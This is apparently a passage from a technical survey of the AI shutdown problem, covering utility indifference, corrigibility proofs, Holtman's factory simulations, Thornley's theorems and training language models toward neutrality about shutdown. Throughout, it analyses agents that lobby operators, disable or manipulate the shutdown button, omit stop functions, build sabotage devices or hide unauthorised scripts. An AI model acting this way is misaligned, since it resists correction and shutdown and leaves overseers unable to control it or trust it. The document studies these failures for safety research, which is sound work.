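In the approval example, an approved job is worth 10 on average and stopping is worth 4, so the designer adds 6 to the stopping branch. Both branches are then worth 10, so the probability of approval no longer affects the average. Leaving the operator alone gives 10, while making approval more or less likely gives 9, because the effort subtracts 1. The agent still stops properly after a refusal, because it gets the 6 whatever it does next but the 4 only by stopping.

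### Why the compensation cannot be a fixed number

The figure of 6 is right only if the agent knows nothing about the particular job. Suppose it learns, before asking, whether the job is easy and worth 18 or hard and worth 2. With a fixed 6, stopping counts as 10 in both cases.

| Job | Leave approval at 0.5 | Push it up to 0.9 | Push it down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | **16.2** | 9.8 |
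| Hard | 6 | 1.8 | **8.2** |

The agent now lobbies for approval of easy jobs and for refusal of hard ones. To prevent this, the compensation has to equalise the branches given what the agent currently knows, which means 14 for an easy job and −2 for a hard one. Stopping then counts as 18 for an easy job and 2 for a hard one, the same as running the job, so lobbying is again a waste of effort.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how exact a fixed amount of compensation has to be. He simulated an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car scores 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Without compensation, an electric car scores 1 both before and after the press. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, it lobbied for delay. When Holtman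 raised the score for electric cars after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The designer would have to find the exact value before starting the agent, because if people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that choice too. Alternatively, the agent could calculate the compensation itself at the moment of the press.

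### The detonator and the wire

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference*, a short report by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2010). Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A capable AI would neutralize the detonator or the guard first. The designer could try to make the AI value being destroyed exactly as much as defecting successfully. But this would require knowing how much the AI values defection, and anyone who knew that could remove the motive directly.

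Armstrong's method works without that knowledge. It uses a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the AI blows up. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to this event. Let $U_1$ be the AI's expected utility over those in which the explosion happens, and $U_0$ its expected utility over those in which it does not. The designer leaves the utility $u$ unchanged in every world without an explosion, and replaces it in each world $\omega$ with one by

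$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U_1 + U_0.$$

The subtraction cancels what the AI expects from the explosion, and the addition gives it what it would have expected without one. Both groups of worlds then have the average value $U_0$, so the AI's earlier decisions don't depend on how likely the explosion is. The designer can therefore make the explosion almost certain. Each history has its own $U_1$ and $U_0$, so the compensation depends on what the AI has learned. The same rule gives the 14 and the −2 in the approval example.

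Armstrong wanted a quantum event because its probability stays fixed whatever the AI finds out. If the AI could work out in advance that the explosion was certain, $U_0$ would be an average over impossible worlds, and the formula would divide zero by zero. A person's decision doesn't have a fixed probability in this sense, so *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random device has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI gets the same value when the signal passes as when the device blocks it. It has accurate beliefs about the button but acts as if the signal will never get through.

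### The 2015 shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, turned the idea into a precise problem with five requirements in *Corrigibility* (2015). The agent must shut down if somebody presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent a press, and none to cause one. It may build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. If nobody presses the button, it should pursue its normal goal. They rejected penalising manipulation, because an agent that still gains from manipulating people would look for methods that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover.

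In their model, the agent takes an action $a$, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and then acts again. They prove that a fixed value for shutdown leads to steering if it is too low or too high, and warn that too high a value might lead the agent to do harm on purpose so that people reach for the button. Nor is it enough for the agent to start out indifferent, since an agent that later wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it did before. So they add a term that the agent calculates. With C standing for "nobody presses the button", the utility is G if C is true and D + f(a) if it is false, where

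$$f(a) = E[G \mid C; a] - E[D \mid \text{not } C; a].$$

Both branches then have the same expected value, which gives

$$E[U; a] = E[G \mid C; a].$$

Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like one that is sure nobody will press the button. If somebody does press it, the agent shuts down, because its second action cannot change f(a).

The right-hand side of the last equation is the conditional value of G, so this agent too would get the operator to refuse every hard job. Soares and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the coin has landed heads whenever the button stays unpressed, and f(a) makes a press worth the same amount. They compare this to "managing the news", a charge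 that the philosopher David Lewis made against a rival theory of rational choice.

The problem is that the agent calculates the compensation too early. In the coin example, it learns the result of the toss and the state of the button in the same observation, but f(a) depends only on the action before that. If the agent calculated the amount after seeing the coin, a press on tails would be worth 0 and it would gain nothing from the arm. Likewise, if the agent compensates each refusal according to whether that job was easy or hard, it averages 10 no matter which jobs are refused.

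Holtman's simulations support this diagnosis. He let the factory agent trade a certain 10 cars for a gamble between 20 and none. The gamble came with an arm that presses the button after a loss. Under a version of the 2015 formula, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. When the agent calculated the compensation from the situation at the moment of the press, it refused to gamble if its chance of winning was below 50%. At better odds it still accepted both the gamble and the arm, because it was indifferent to whether the arm shut it down.

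### Three aims for indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three things a designer may want from these methods and give formulas for each. Their example is a robot at a concert that is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and judging by looks whether a visitor is an adult is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification, and loses 1 if a human, who checks a random 1% of visitors, has to correct its decision. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, for an expected reward of 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it went by looks.

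**Rewards that depend on an event.** The designer wants reward $R_1$ to apply if an event X happens and $R_0$ if it does not, without giving the agent a motive to change the probability of X. Let $I_X$ be 1 if X happens and 0 if it does not. The obvious formula is

$$R = I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0,$$

which is branching utility. It is safe if X is unriggable, meaning that no choice of policy changes the expected value of $I_X$. The robot can rig the event "this visitor has a wristband", so the designer has to replace it.

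One replacement is the event Y that X *would* have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy $\pi_0$. If $h$ is the agent's history so far and $s$ ranges over the possible starting situations, then

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0).$$

The agent's actions can reveal the starting situation but cannot change it, so Y is unriggable. The designer therefore uses Y in place of X in the reward. If the robot's default policy is to ask everyone for identification, Y amounts to "this visitor is an adult", and the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands. In the approval example, Y could be "the operator would have approved a plain, standard request". Persuading the operator doesn't change how they would have answered that request. However, the operator's actual answer then matters only as evidence about the hypothetical one, so if they refuse for a new reason,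 the refusal may have no effect. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method does not suit cases where people are meant to control the agent through X.

For those cases they use two unriggable events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, and the reward

$$R = I_{Y_1} R_1 + I_{Y_0} R_0.$$

Under every policy, $Y_1$ must be at most as likely as X, and $Y_0$ at most as likely as X not happening. Each event must also be statistically independent of the reward it goes with. Once X is certain, $Y_0$ is impossible, so only $R_1$ is left for the agent to pursue. For the robot, $Y_1$ is "a human checked this visitor and found valid identification" and $Y_0$ is "a human checked and found none". The robot cannot cause the checks, so at the door it judges visitors by their appearance, and at the bar it still serves whoever is wearing a wristband. This works only if the robot can never be sure that nobody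 checked a visitor, because neither reward would apply if it were sure.

**Acting as if an event could not happen.** For an unriggable event Z and any constant $c$, the designer uses

$$R' = c\, I_Z + (1 - I_Z) R.$$

Nothing the agent does affects its reward when Z happens, so it chooses whatever is best when Z doesn't happen. An agent with a constant reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain of tails. If Z is "no human checks this visitor", the robot behaves as if a human checked everyone, though its beliefs remain accurate. Giving everyone a wristband is then worth 0 per visitor and going by looks is worth 1/6, so the robot goes by looks, and checking 1% of visitors has the same effect on its behavior as checking them all.

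**Changing reward functions without anticipating the change.** Suppose the agent should maximise R until time $t$ and R′ afterwards. Just after the change, it receives a one-off corrective reward

$$K = V^*(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', \pi, h_{t+1}),$$

where $V^*(R, h_{t+1})$ is the most it could still have expected under R, and $V(R', \pi, h_{t+1})$ is what it now expects under R′ from its own policy $\pi$. Before the change, the expected value of R′ cancels out and only R matters. Afterwards K is a settled amount, and only R′ matters. If the robot's reward changes in this way between the door and the bar, K cancels everything that extra wristbands would have earned it. Armstrong's 2015 paper has the same rule for utility functions. An agent that switches from $u$ to $v$ gets $v$, minus the value of $v$ it expects after switching, plus the value of $u$ it would have expected if something had blocked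 the switch.

Such an agent never prepares for a change, even if it knows exactly when the change will come. Armstrong describes an agent that can act now for some gain or later for a larger one, but whose goal will change before the later opportunity. It waits for the larger gain, and then never acts because its goal has changed. In Holtman's factory, the agent interrupts production in the last step before the press to build a better petrol line, which it never uses. Armstrong says that indifference requires this disregard for later goals, but concedes that it may be undesirable.

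### The button and the agent's successors

Indifference removes the agent's motive to prevent a button press, but also its motive to keep the button working. Armstrong acknowledges that the AI may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials, and concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* makes preserving the switch a requirement, along with neither preventing nor causing a press.

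The gap matters most when an agent writes software or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues consider an agent about to program heavy machinery for a construction site. They prove that it will not include a function to stop the machinery on command if doing so causes even the smallest loss under its normal goal. Suppose that leaving out the stop function raises the value of the approved job from 10 to 10.01 and lowers the value of stopping from 4 to −1,000. The compensation then rises from 6 to 1,010.01, which offsets the lower value of stopping. Both branches are worth 10.01 to the agent instead of 10, so it leaves the function out.

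Armstrong's 2015 paper replies only that a small tweak to the framework may resolve such problems, without giving one. Holtman gives a full answer. He argues that part of the 2015 result comes from a model in which nothing can alter the agent's reward function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In his own model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent judges successors by its current reward function. A successor with an altered shutdown goal would do worse after the button is pressed, and the compensation would not make up for the loss, so the agent keeps that goal intact.

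That protects the goal but not the means of carrying it out. In one simulation, the agent would not give up even one car to stop a process that would later disable electric production, which it needed after the press. Holtman therefore added a second term, which deducts 10,000 whenever the value still obtainable under the after-press goal falls below a set minimum. The deduction also applies in the hypothetical future from which the agent calculates its compensation, so it gives the agent no reason to hurry or delay the press. With this term, the agent gave up the car. It had also been indifferent between two equally expensive options for a second production line, only one of which it could stop, and it now chose that one.

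Holtman concludes that this safety layer meets all five of the 2015 requirements, but his deduction does not cover a helper that makes only petrol engines, because the after-press goal counts finished cars. For that case he relies on the expectation that capable agents will prefer helpers they can redirect, which is plausible, but he does not prove it. His proofs also assume that the agent can always preserve its reward function. In a simulation, the agent without the second term accepted six extra cars from an outside party in return for dropping the compensation term.

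He also found that the agent could manipulate the calculation of its compensation, which subtracts the value that an agent with only the after-press goal could obtain. The factory agent had an incentive to build a device that would detect such an agent and sabotage its electric production. The device would never act against the real agent, whose reward function is different, but it lowered the amount subtracted and so raised the compensation. The agent then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the compensation sooner. A revised formula removes the incentive to build the device by making the hypothetical agent look the same as the real one to any detector. But Holtman reports a later finding that an agent can meet every listed requirement and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

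### Small gains from pressing or avoiding the button

Compensation makes the two branches equally valuable to the agent, but it does not cancel a separate gain from pressing or disabling the button. Holtman tested this by letting either action change the number of cars the factory made in that step. The agent left the button alone if the action reduced output by 1%, was indifferent if output stayed the same, and either pressed or disabled the button if output rose by 1%.

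*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much such a small difference can matter. Its agent learns what a human wants from the human's recommendations, but there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the agent's code makes a very harmful outcome look valuable. On shutdown, the agent receives the value it would have expected if it had reached the button and carried on. The faulty agent goes to the button and lets the human shut it down if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but goes around the button if that would leave it slightly better off. In the second case, the harmful outcome, worth −50, occurs 5% of the time whatever the human recommends. This contributes −2.5 to the average value, more than the rest of the game can make up.

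Carey also considers compensating the agent for what it could have gained by avoiding shutdown altogether. The agent would then be exactly indifferent between shutdown and its best alternative, so nothing would determine which it chose. The designer could have it defer to the human whenever options tie, but these two would tie wherever shutdown was available. The agent would have to wait for instructions at every such point, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

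Holtman and Carey agree on the mechanism but differ on how easily a designer can control it. Holtman thinks it is usually not very difficult to ensure that interfering with the button would leave the agent worse off. In his design, the agent may pursue its normal goal only while it keeps receiving signed permission messages from a remote centre, so to disable the button it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. Carey considers it just as realistic that the agent could gain slightly by putting the button's physical or computing resources to another use.

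Holtman's design is a good defence against a deliberate attack on the button, but Carey's worry is more relevant to ordinary work. Asking for approval takes time and monitoring uses computing power, so an agent saves something by skipping either one. The designer would have to ensure that the agent loses more than it gains from every such shortcut. The agent is sensitive to these small savings because it treats the branches as exactly equal, so any small advantage breaks the tie. With incomplete preferences, a slightly better version of one branch can remain unranked against the other.

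## Preferences that do not rank the two branches against each other

Compensation tries to make the two branches exactly equal in value. Another approach is to build an agent that doesn't rank them against each other. The case for this starts with *The shutdown problem*, in which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that do rank the branches. A designer can look through the theorems' assumptions for ones that a safer agent might not satisfy.

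### How a preference turns into steering

In the first theorem, an agent has three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case there is some chance that people press it. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers that chance, or try to cause one, which raises it. Neither attempt uses any resources or has any other effect. Given six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers its prospects after a press.

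| Assumption | What it requires of the agent | Its role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Two histories are equally good if they differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button | Makes the attempt itself irrelevant |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | Extends this from single histories to uncertain prospects |
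| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X rather than Y | Turns a preference between branches into one between probabilities |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Links the separate comparisons |
| Option Set Independence | A preference between X and Y doesn't depend on what else is available | Allows comparisons with prospects that no action offers |
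| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what would follow each action and judges the action by that | Turns a preference between prospects into one between actions |

Suppose the agent would rather stay on, and the chance of a press is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press. By the two indifference assumptions, staying on is equally good whether or not the agent has tampered with the button, and the same is true of shutting down. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a 0.1 chance of a press to a 0.5 chance if everything else is as it would be had it left the button alone. No action combines the 0.1 chance with the prospects of leaving the button alone, so the proof needs Option Set Independence. The prospects after tampering are equally good, so by Transitivity the agent would also rather have those prospects with a 0.1 chance of a press than leave the button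 alone. By Backward Induction, tampering amounts to having those prospects with that chance, so the agent tampers.

The proof does not assume that the agent has a utility function, so it covers more agents than Soares and colleagues' 2015 result, but it applies only to agents that prefer one branch to the other. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents usually do. That theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or finds them exactly equally good.

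His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent finds 3 facts in a short run exactly as good as 2 in a long run, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

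The third theorem deals with agents that must give something up to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether it shuts down after the first step or stays on for one more step and finds nothing. Then it prefers finding nothing at first and 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 facts and shutting down. It would give up 50 facts to stay on. A more patient agent would give up more, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. The theorem concerns preferences between outcomes, so whether such an agent tampers with the button depends on how much it would have to give up to do so.

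The natural assumption to reject is that the agent is indifferent to having manipulated the button. Trainers could try to remove this indifference by penalising manipulation, but Thornley, like Soares and colleagues, doubts that this would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of manipulation that came up in training, or its aversion might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity.

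### What the agent prefers once somebody asks

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the first theorem describes the wrong preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it has an unconditional preference for eating it. Conditional on being told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. Thorstad says Thornley's agent resembles the dog before he tells it to drop the thing.

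Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before the agent decides what to do about the button. The request is evidence that carrying on could turn out very badly, so an agent that wants good outcomes may now expect shutdown to be better. The request also becomes part of the history, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between complying and tampering.

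Only the second of these rejects one of Thornley's premises, indifference to attempted manipulation. The first keeps all six premises and changes which branch the agent prefers, and the theorem then correctly predicts that the agent will try to bring about its own shutdown. So Thorstad hasn't refuted the theorem, but he disputes whether it supports the claim that people could not shut down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. He argues that this claim requires assuming that the agent cares very little about what people want, even after an emphatic warning. He is right that the theorem does not establish that assumption.

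Conditional preferences do not remove the motive for steering, though. In Thorstad's model the person speaks first, so the agent cannot influence whether the request comes. A dog that always drops food when told may still learn to eat out of earshot. The agent with branching utility in the approval example also stops properly after a refusal, but it lobbies beforehand. An agent that values requests as information has some reason to let them arrive, but that reason depends on how much it expects to learn from them.

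### Unranked options and ties

The other assumption designers have tried to drop is Completeness. Let A be continuing to work and finding 5 facts, A+ be continuing and finding 6, and S be shutting down now. The agent prefers A+ to A. If it considers A and S equally good, it must also prefer A+ to S, so one extra fact is enough to give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

An agent with incomplete preferences can instead leave both A and A+ unranked against S, while still preferring A+ to A. Giving each option a single utility number can't represent this, because A and A+ would both need the same number as S, but A+ would also need a higher number than A. People often have preferences like these. Someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose when one pays an extra hundred pounds a year, which shows that the careers were not tied.

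In work on training such agents, researchers define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. This makes the property measurable, but a lack of preference is not enough to make an agent safe. An agent with no preference between allowing shutdown and resisting it might resist half the time. The designer needs an agent that won't resist when it would have to give something up to do so, and such an agent needs a rule for choices in which both branches remain possible.

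### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes that the agent have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a complete history of the agent's situations and actions, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. The agent still ranks trajectories of the same length. In the example with facts, it prefers 5 facts to 4 within each length, but has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that combine a short run with a long one.

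Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, build on a proof by Thornley that this pattern, together with some other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality. Take two options that leave all the same lengths possible. If one is better given some length, and at least as good given every other, a neutral agent always chooses it, however the two options differ in the probabilities of those lengths. A stronger version makes the agent maximise

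$$\sum_l w_l\, E_\pi[G \mid L = l],$$

where $L$ is the length and the weights $w_l$ are probabilities that the agent treats as outside its control. In ordinary expected value, those weights would depend on the policy $\pi$, which is what gives the agent a reason to steer.

One of the test questions in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows the difference. An AI is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance that it will shut down after 60,000 steps, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance that it will shut down after 110,000 steps, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but then the drafts score only 3 and 8. The expected score rises from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises it will interfere. A neutral agent will not, because the draft scores one point lower at each shutdown time.

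A possible advantage over compensation is that nobody has to calculate how much each branch is worth. Even if the agent has bad goals when choosing among runs of the same length, its neutrality between lengths should still keep it from giving anything up to avoid shutdown. The proposal is meant as a backstop for that case. It helps only if neutrality is easier to instil than good goals. The argument that it is easier rests on trainers being able to observe a run's length and on neutrality being simple. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared neutrality with good goals in this respect.

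### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents with a reward that shrinks when they keep choosing the same length. The agent plays a series of rounds in environments that look identical to it. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

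where $n$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect at this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ means that the best short run and the best long run earn the same basic reward. With two lengths and $\lambda$ = 0.8, choosing the same length again in the second round multiplies the reward by about 0.89, and switching multiplies it by about 1.12. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately. It does best by choosing each length half the time and then collecting as much as possible.

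Two scores measure whether this works. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always picks the same one to 1 if it picks each equally often. The usefulness score is the fraction the agent collects of the coins available at its chosen length.

Thornley and colleagues found that their agents learned both behaviours in gridworlds, small mazes of square cells. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on the same kind of task, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. In one maze, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that gives it a third. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the two-step run and a coin worth 4 in the three-step run. On mazes they had not seen in training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality, while agents with the new reward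 scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. The new reward also raised usefulness on these mazes, from 0.67 to 0.74 with PPO and from 0.64 to 0.74 with A2C, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training mazes. The rise surprised the researchers, who suggest that random choice keeps agents from overfitting to the training mazes.

The later experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training questions described a task and offered a better and a worse result at a shorter and a longer length. One set of 500 test questions had the same form but covered new kinds of tasks. Another 500 resembled the mayor's speech, in that the model could give something up to make a longer run more likely. Unlike the training questions, these involved probabilities.

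| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The third row is the most informative, because a model that had merely learned to answer at random would end up near 0.5, and both models moved well below that. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models. At a probability of 0.3, a model that samples its answers would still give something up to influence its shutdown in about three cases out of ten. A model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never do so, but it would also pick the same length every time it saw a given question, which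 counts as a preference under the behavioural definition.

Three control tests checked how the models responded to other payoffs. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score at each length, was close to indifferent when it carried no penalty, and weakly avoided it when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this raised the score at each length, so it seems to have learned something more like a general aversion to it.

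*Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes an earlier experiment in which a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, was told explicitly that it could influence a human overseer. Training lowered how often it did so from 91% to 47%. This is weak evidence for neutrality, since a model that chose between the two options at random would influence the overseer about as often.

### Small gains, covert action and stability

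Carey's worry about small savings still applies when preferences are incomplete. If skipping a request for approval saves a little computing time at each length, a neutral agent will skip it, just as Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when that raised the score at each length. Leaving the branches unranked removes the agent's reason to accept a loss in order to steer between them, but the agent still has a reason to steer when doing so brings a net benefit.

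Neutral agents can also manage the news, as the agent does in Soares and colleagues' example of the coin and mechanical arm. Suppose a coin pays the agent 10 on heads and nothing on tails, but only if the agent is still running when the payment arrives. The operator presses the shutdown button half the time, whatever the coin shows, so the long runs are worth 5 on average. If the agent can build a free device that blocks the button after heads, two thirds of the long runs will follow heads, and their average value will rise to about 6.7. The short runs pay nothing either way. Building the device is therefore better given a long run and no worse given a short one, so a neutral agent builds it, even though the device interferes with shutdown.

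Defenders of the proposal expect such behaviour to be easy to spot. A reply posted under *Towards Shutdownable Agents* argues this about agents that create other agents. It concedes that the proposal doesn't guarantee that the created agents will accept shutdown, but notes that exact copies of a neutral agent will also be neutral, and that making a capable copy that isn't neutral would take a separate training process. It adds that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide its actions just to avoid shutdown, so people would probably notice and intervene.

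That is reasonable if people respond to misbehaviour by shutting the agent down. But an operator who finds an unauthorised script may well delete it and let the agent keep running. The run is then the same length whether or not the agent hides the script, so hiding it helps the agent, and neutrality gives the agent no reason to be open.

Another objection is that incomplete preferences may be unstable. An agent that has A+ might swap it for S, since it lacks a preference between them, and then swap S for A, which is worse than A+. An agent that foresees this might protect itself by ranking all its options, and the second theorem would then apply to it again. It can instead avoid the loss by following a simple rule, which is never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present choice, but a designer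 only needs the agent to be able to follow the rule.

However, the rule can create a preference between the branches. An agent that has given up A+ for shutdown must then reliably choose shutdown over A. Likewise, an agent that has turned down a good opportunity to shut down would have to refuse a worse one later, which is a form of shutdown resistance. Each language-model question involved only one choice, so the results don't show whether trained models would behave this way.

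### What neutrality costs in performance

Thorstad's main complaint about these agents is that they have a high "safety tax", meaning that they give up a lot of performance to be safer. He compares a neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he thinks he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion. This person ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores how its actions affect the length.

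The usefulness score does not reflect this loss. In the maze with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent always takes the long run and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one collects 3 on average, yet both score 1 for usefulness. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, and both scores would still be 1. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and plan to test neutral agents on a measure that is not relative to length.

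His argument is sound for the mazes, where the agent can choose with certainty how long it runs. In deployment, people could usually shut an agent down at any time, so most actions leave all lengths possible. The agent then works as well as it can at each length instead of choosing randomly between short and long runs. The loss occurs only when the agent should give something up to run longer. Some of those cases are ordinary parts of a job, such as asking for an extension when another hour would greatly improve the result. Designers can limit the loss by deciding what counts as the end of a run. For example, if only pressing the shutdown button counts, a robot still has a reason to recharge its battery.

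But they can't remove the loss entirely, because the agent won't give up anything for an honest request to continue, for the same reason that it won't for a manipulative one. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such resistance is too weak to justify a large loss. Nobody has yet measured the loss on realistic work.

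### Giving shutdown or obedience first place

In some designs, the agent does rank the branches, and the designer chooses which one it prefers. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2025) proposes an agent whose goal is to be shut down and that does useful work as a means to that end. Such an agent prefers the fallback to the job. By Thornley's first theorem, it will try to cause a press whenever it can do so without giving anything up, but if it escapes control, its first act should be to switch itself off.

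The simplest version, which Martin and colleagues described in 2016, is an agent that receives negative rewards until it shuts down and zero afterwards. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls it fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down at once if it can. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses two ways to get work out of such an agent. Its designers can make shutdown hard to reach and add a secondary goal for it to pursue if it fails to shut down, or they can promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. A weak agent does the work, but one that turns out to be stronger than expected shuts itself down instead.

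According to the same paper, the agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off. The warning from Soares and colleagues also applies, since the agent could misbehave on purpose to get people to press the button. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that an agent that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

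Another possibility is to put obeying the instruction first, whichever branch it selects. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the problem as a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Each possible act has two parts, whether to shut down and what else to do. The human's message contains the shutdown instruction and preferences over acts. The ranking of tasks and the ranking of shutdown against non-shutdown must not depend on each other.

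The instruction then takes strict priority over the task. The agent first compares two acts by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only if they tie. This makes the utilities non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of the less important good can equal any amount of the more important one. Strict priority answers Thornley's worry that an aversion to manipulation might be too weak, because no opportunity is large enough to outweigh an instruction.

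Strict priority has two drawbacks. First, it governs how the agent responds to an instruction, but an agent that achieves more by working than by stopping still has a reason to influence which instruction it gets, unless the design rules this out separately. Second, because no task can outweigh any loss of compliance, reducing even a tiny chance of having missed an instruction takes precedence over all of the agent's work. An agent that could always reduce that chance a little further by checking again would never do its task.

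## Acting while the condition is uncertain

An agent often has to act before it knows whether its condition holds. The instruction "do G if C, otherwise D" may then give it no guidance, even when each branch is clear. Philosophers discuss this problem through a case about trapped miners, which *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) presents as a paradox. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and a flood is coming. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, and blocking it sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, the water divides and only the lowest miner drowns.

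| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | **9** |

The rescuers should clearly block neither shaft. But while deliberating, they would also accept "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" and "if the miners are in B, we ought to block B". Since the miners must be in one shaft or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one.

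An agent that reasons by cases makes this mistake. It works out the best action for each branch, notes that one branch must apply, and chooses between those two actions. It never considers blocking neither shaft, because that is not the best action in either branch. The implication reading gives the same result. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying both conditionals scores 0.5 by blocking one shaft and 0 by blocking neither, so it blocks one at random and saves five miners on average.

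### Whose information counts

One response to the paradox is to deny that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. On this objectivist view, people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, known and unknown, so the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this is useless to someone who has to decide. An objectivist might reply that people may do what is *probably* best given all the facts. But that wouldn't permit the rescuers to block neither shaft, because they know for certain that doing so is not best given all the facts.

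The reply also fails in everyday cases. At a blind intersection on a country road, there is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best given all the facts, but nobody should do it. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be reasonable, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. A rule for acting under uncertainty therefore has to depend on how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as how likely they are.

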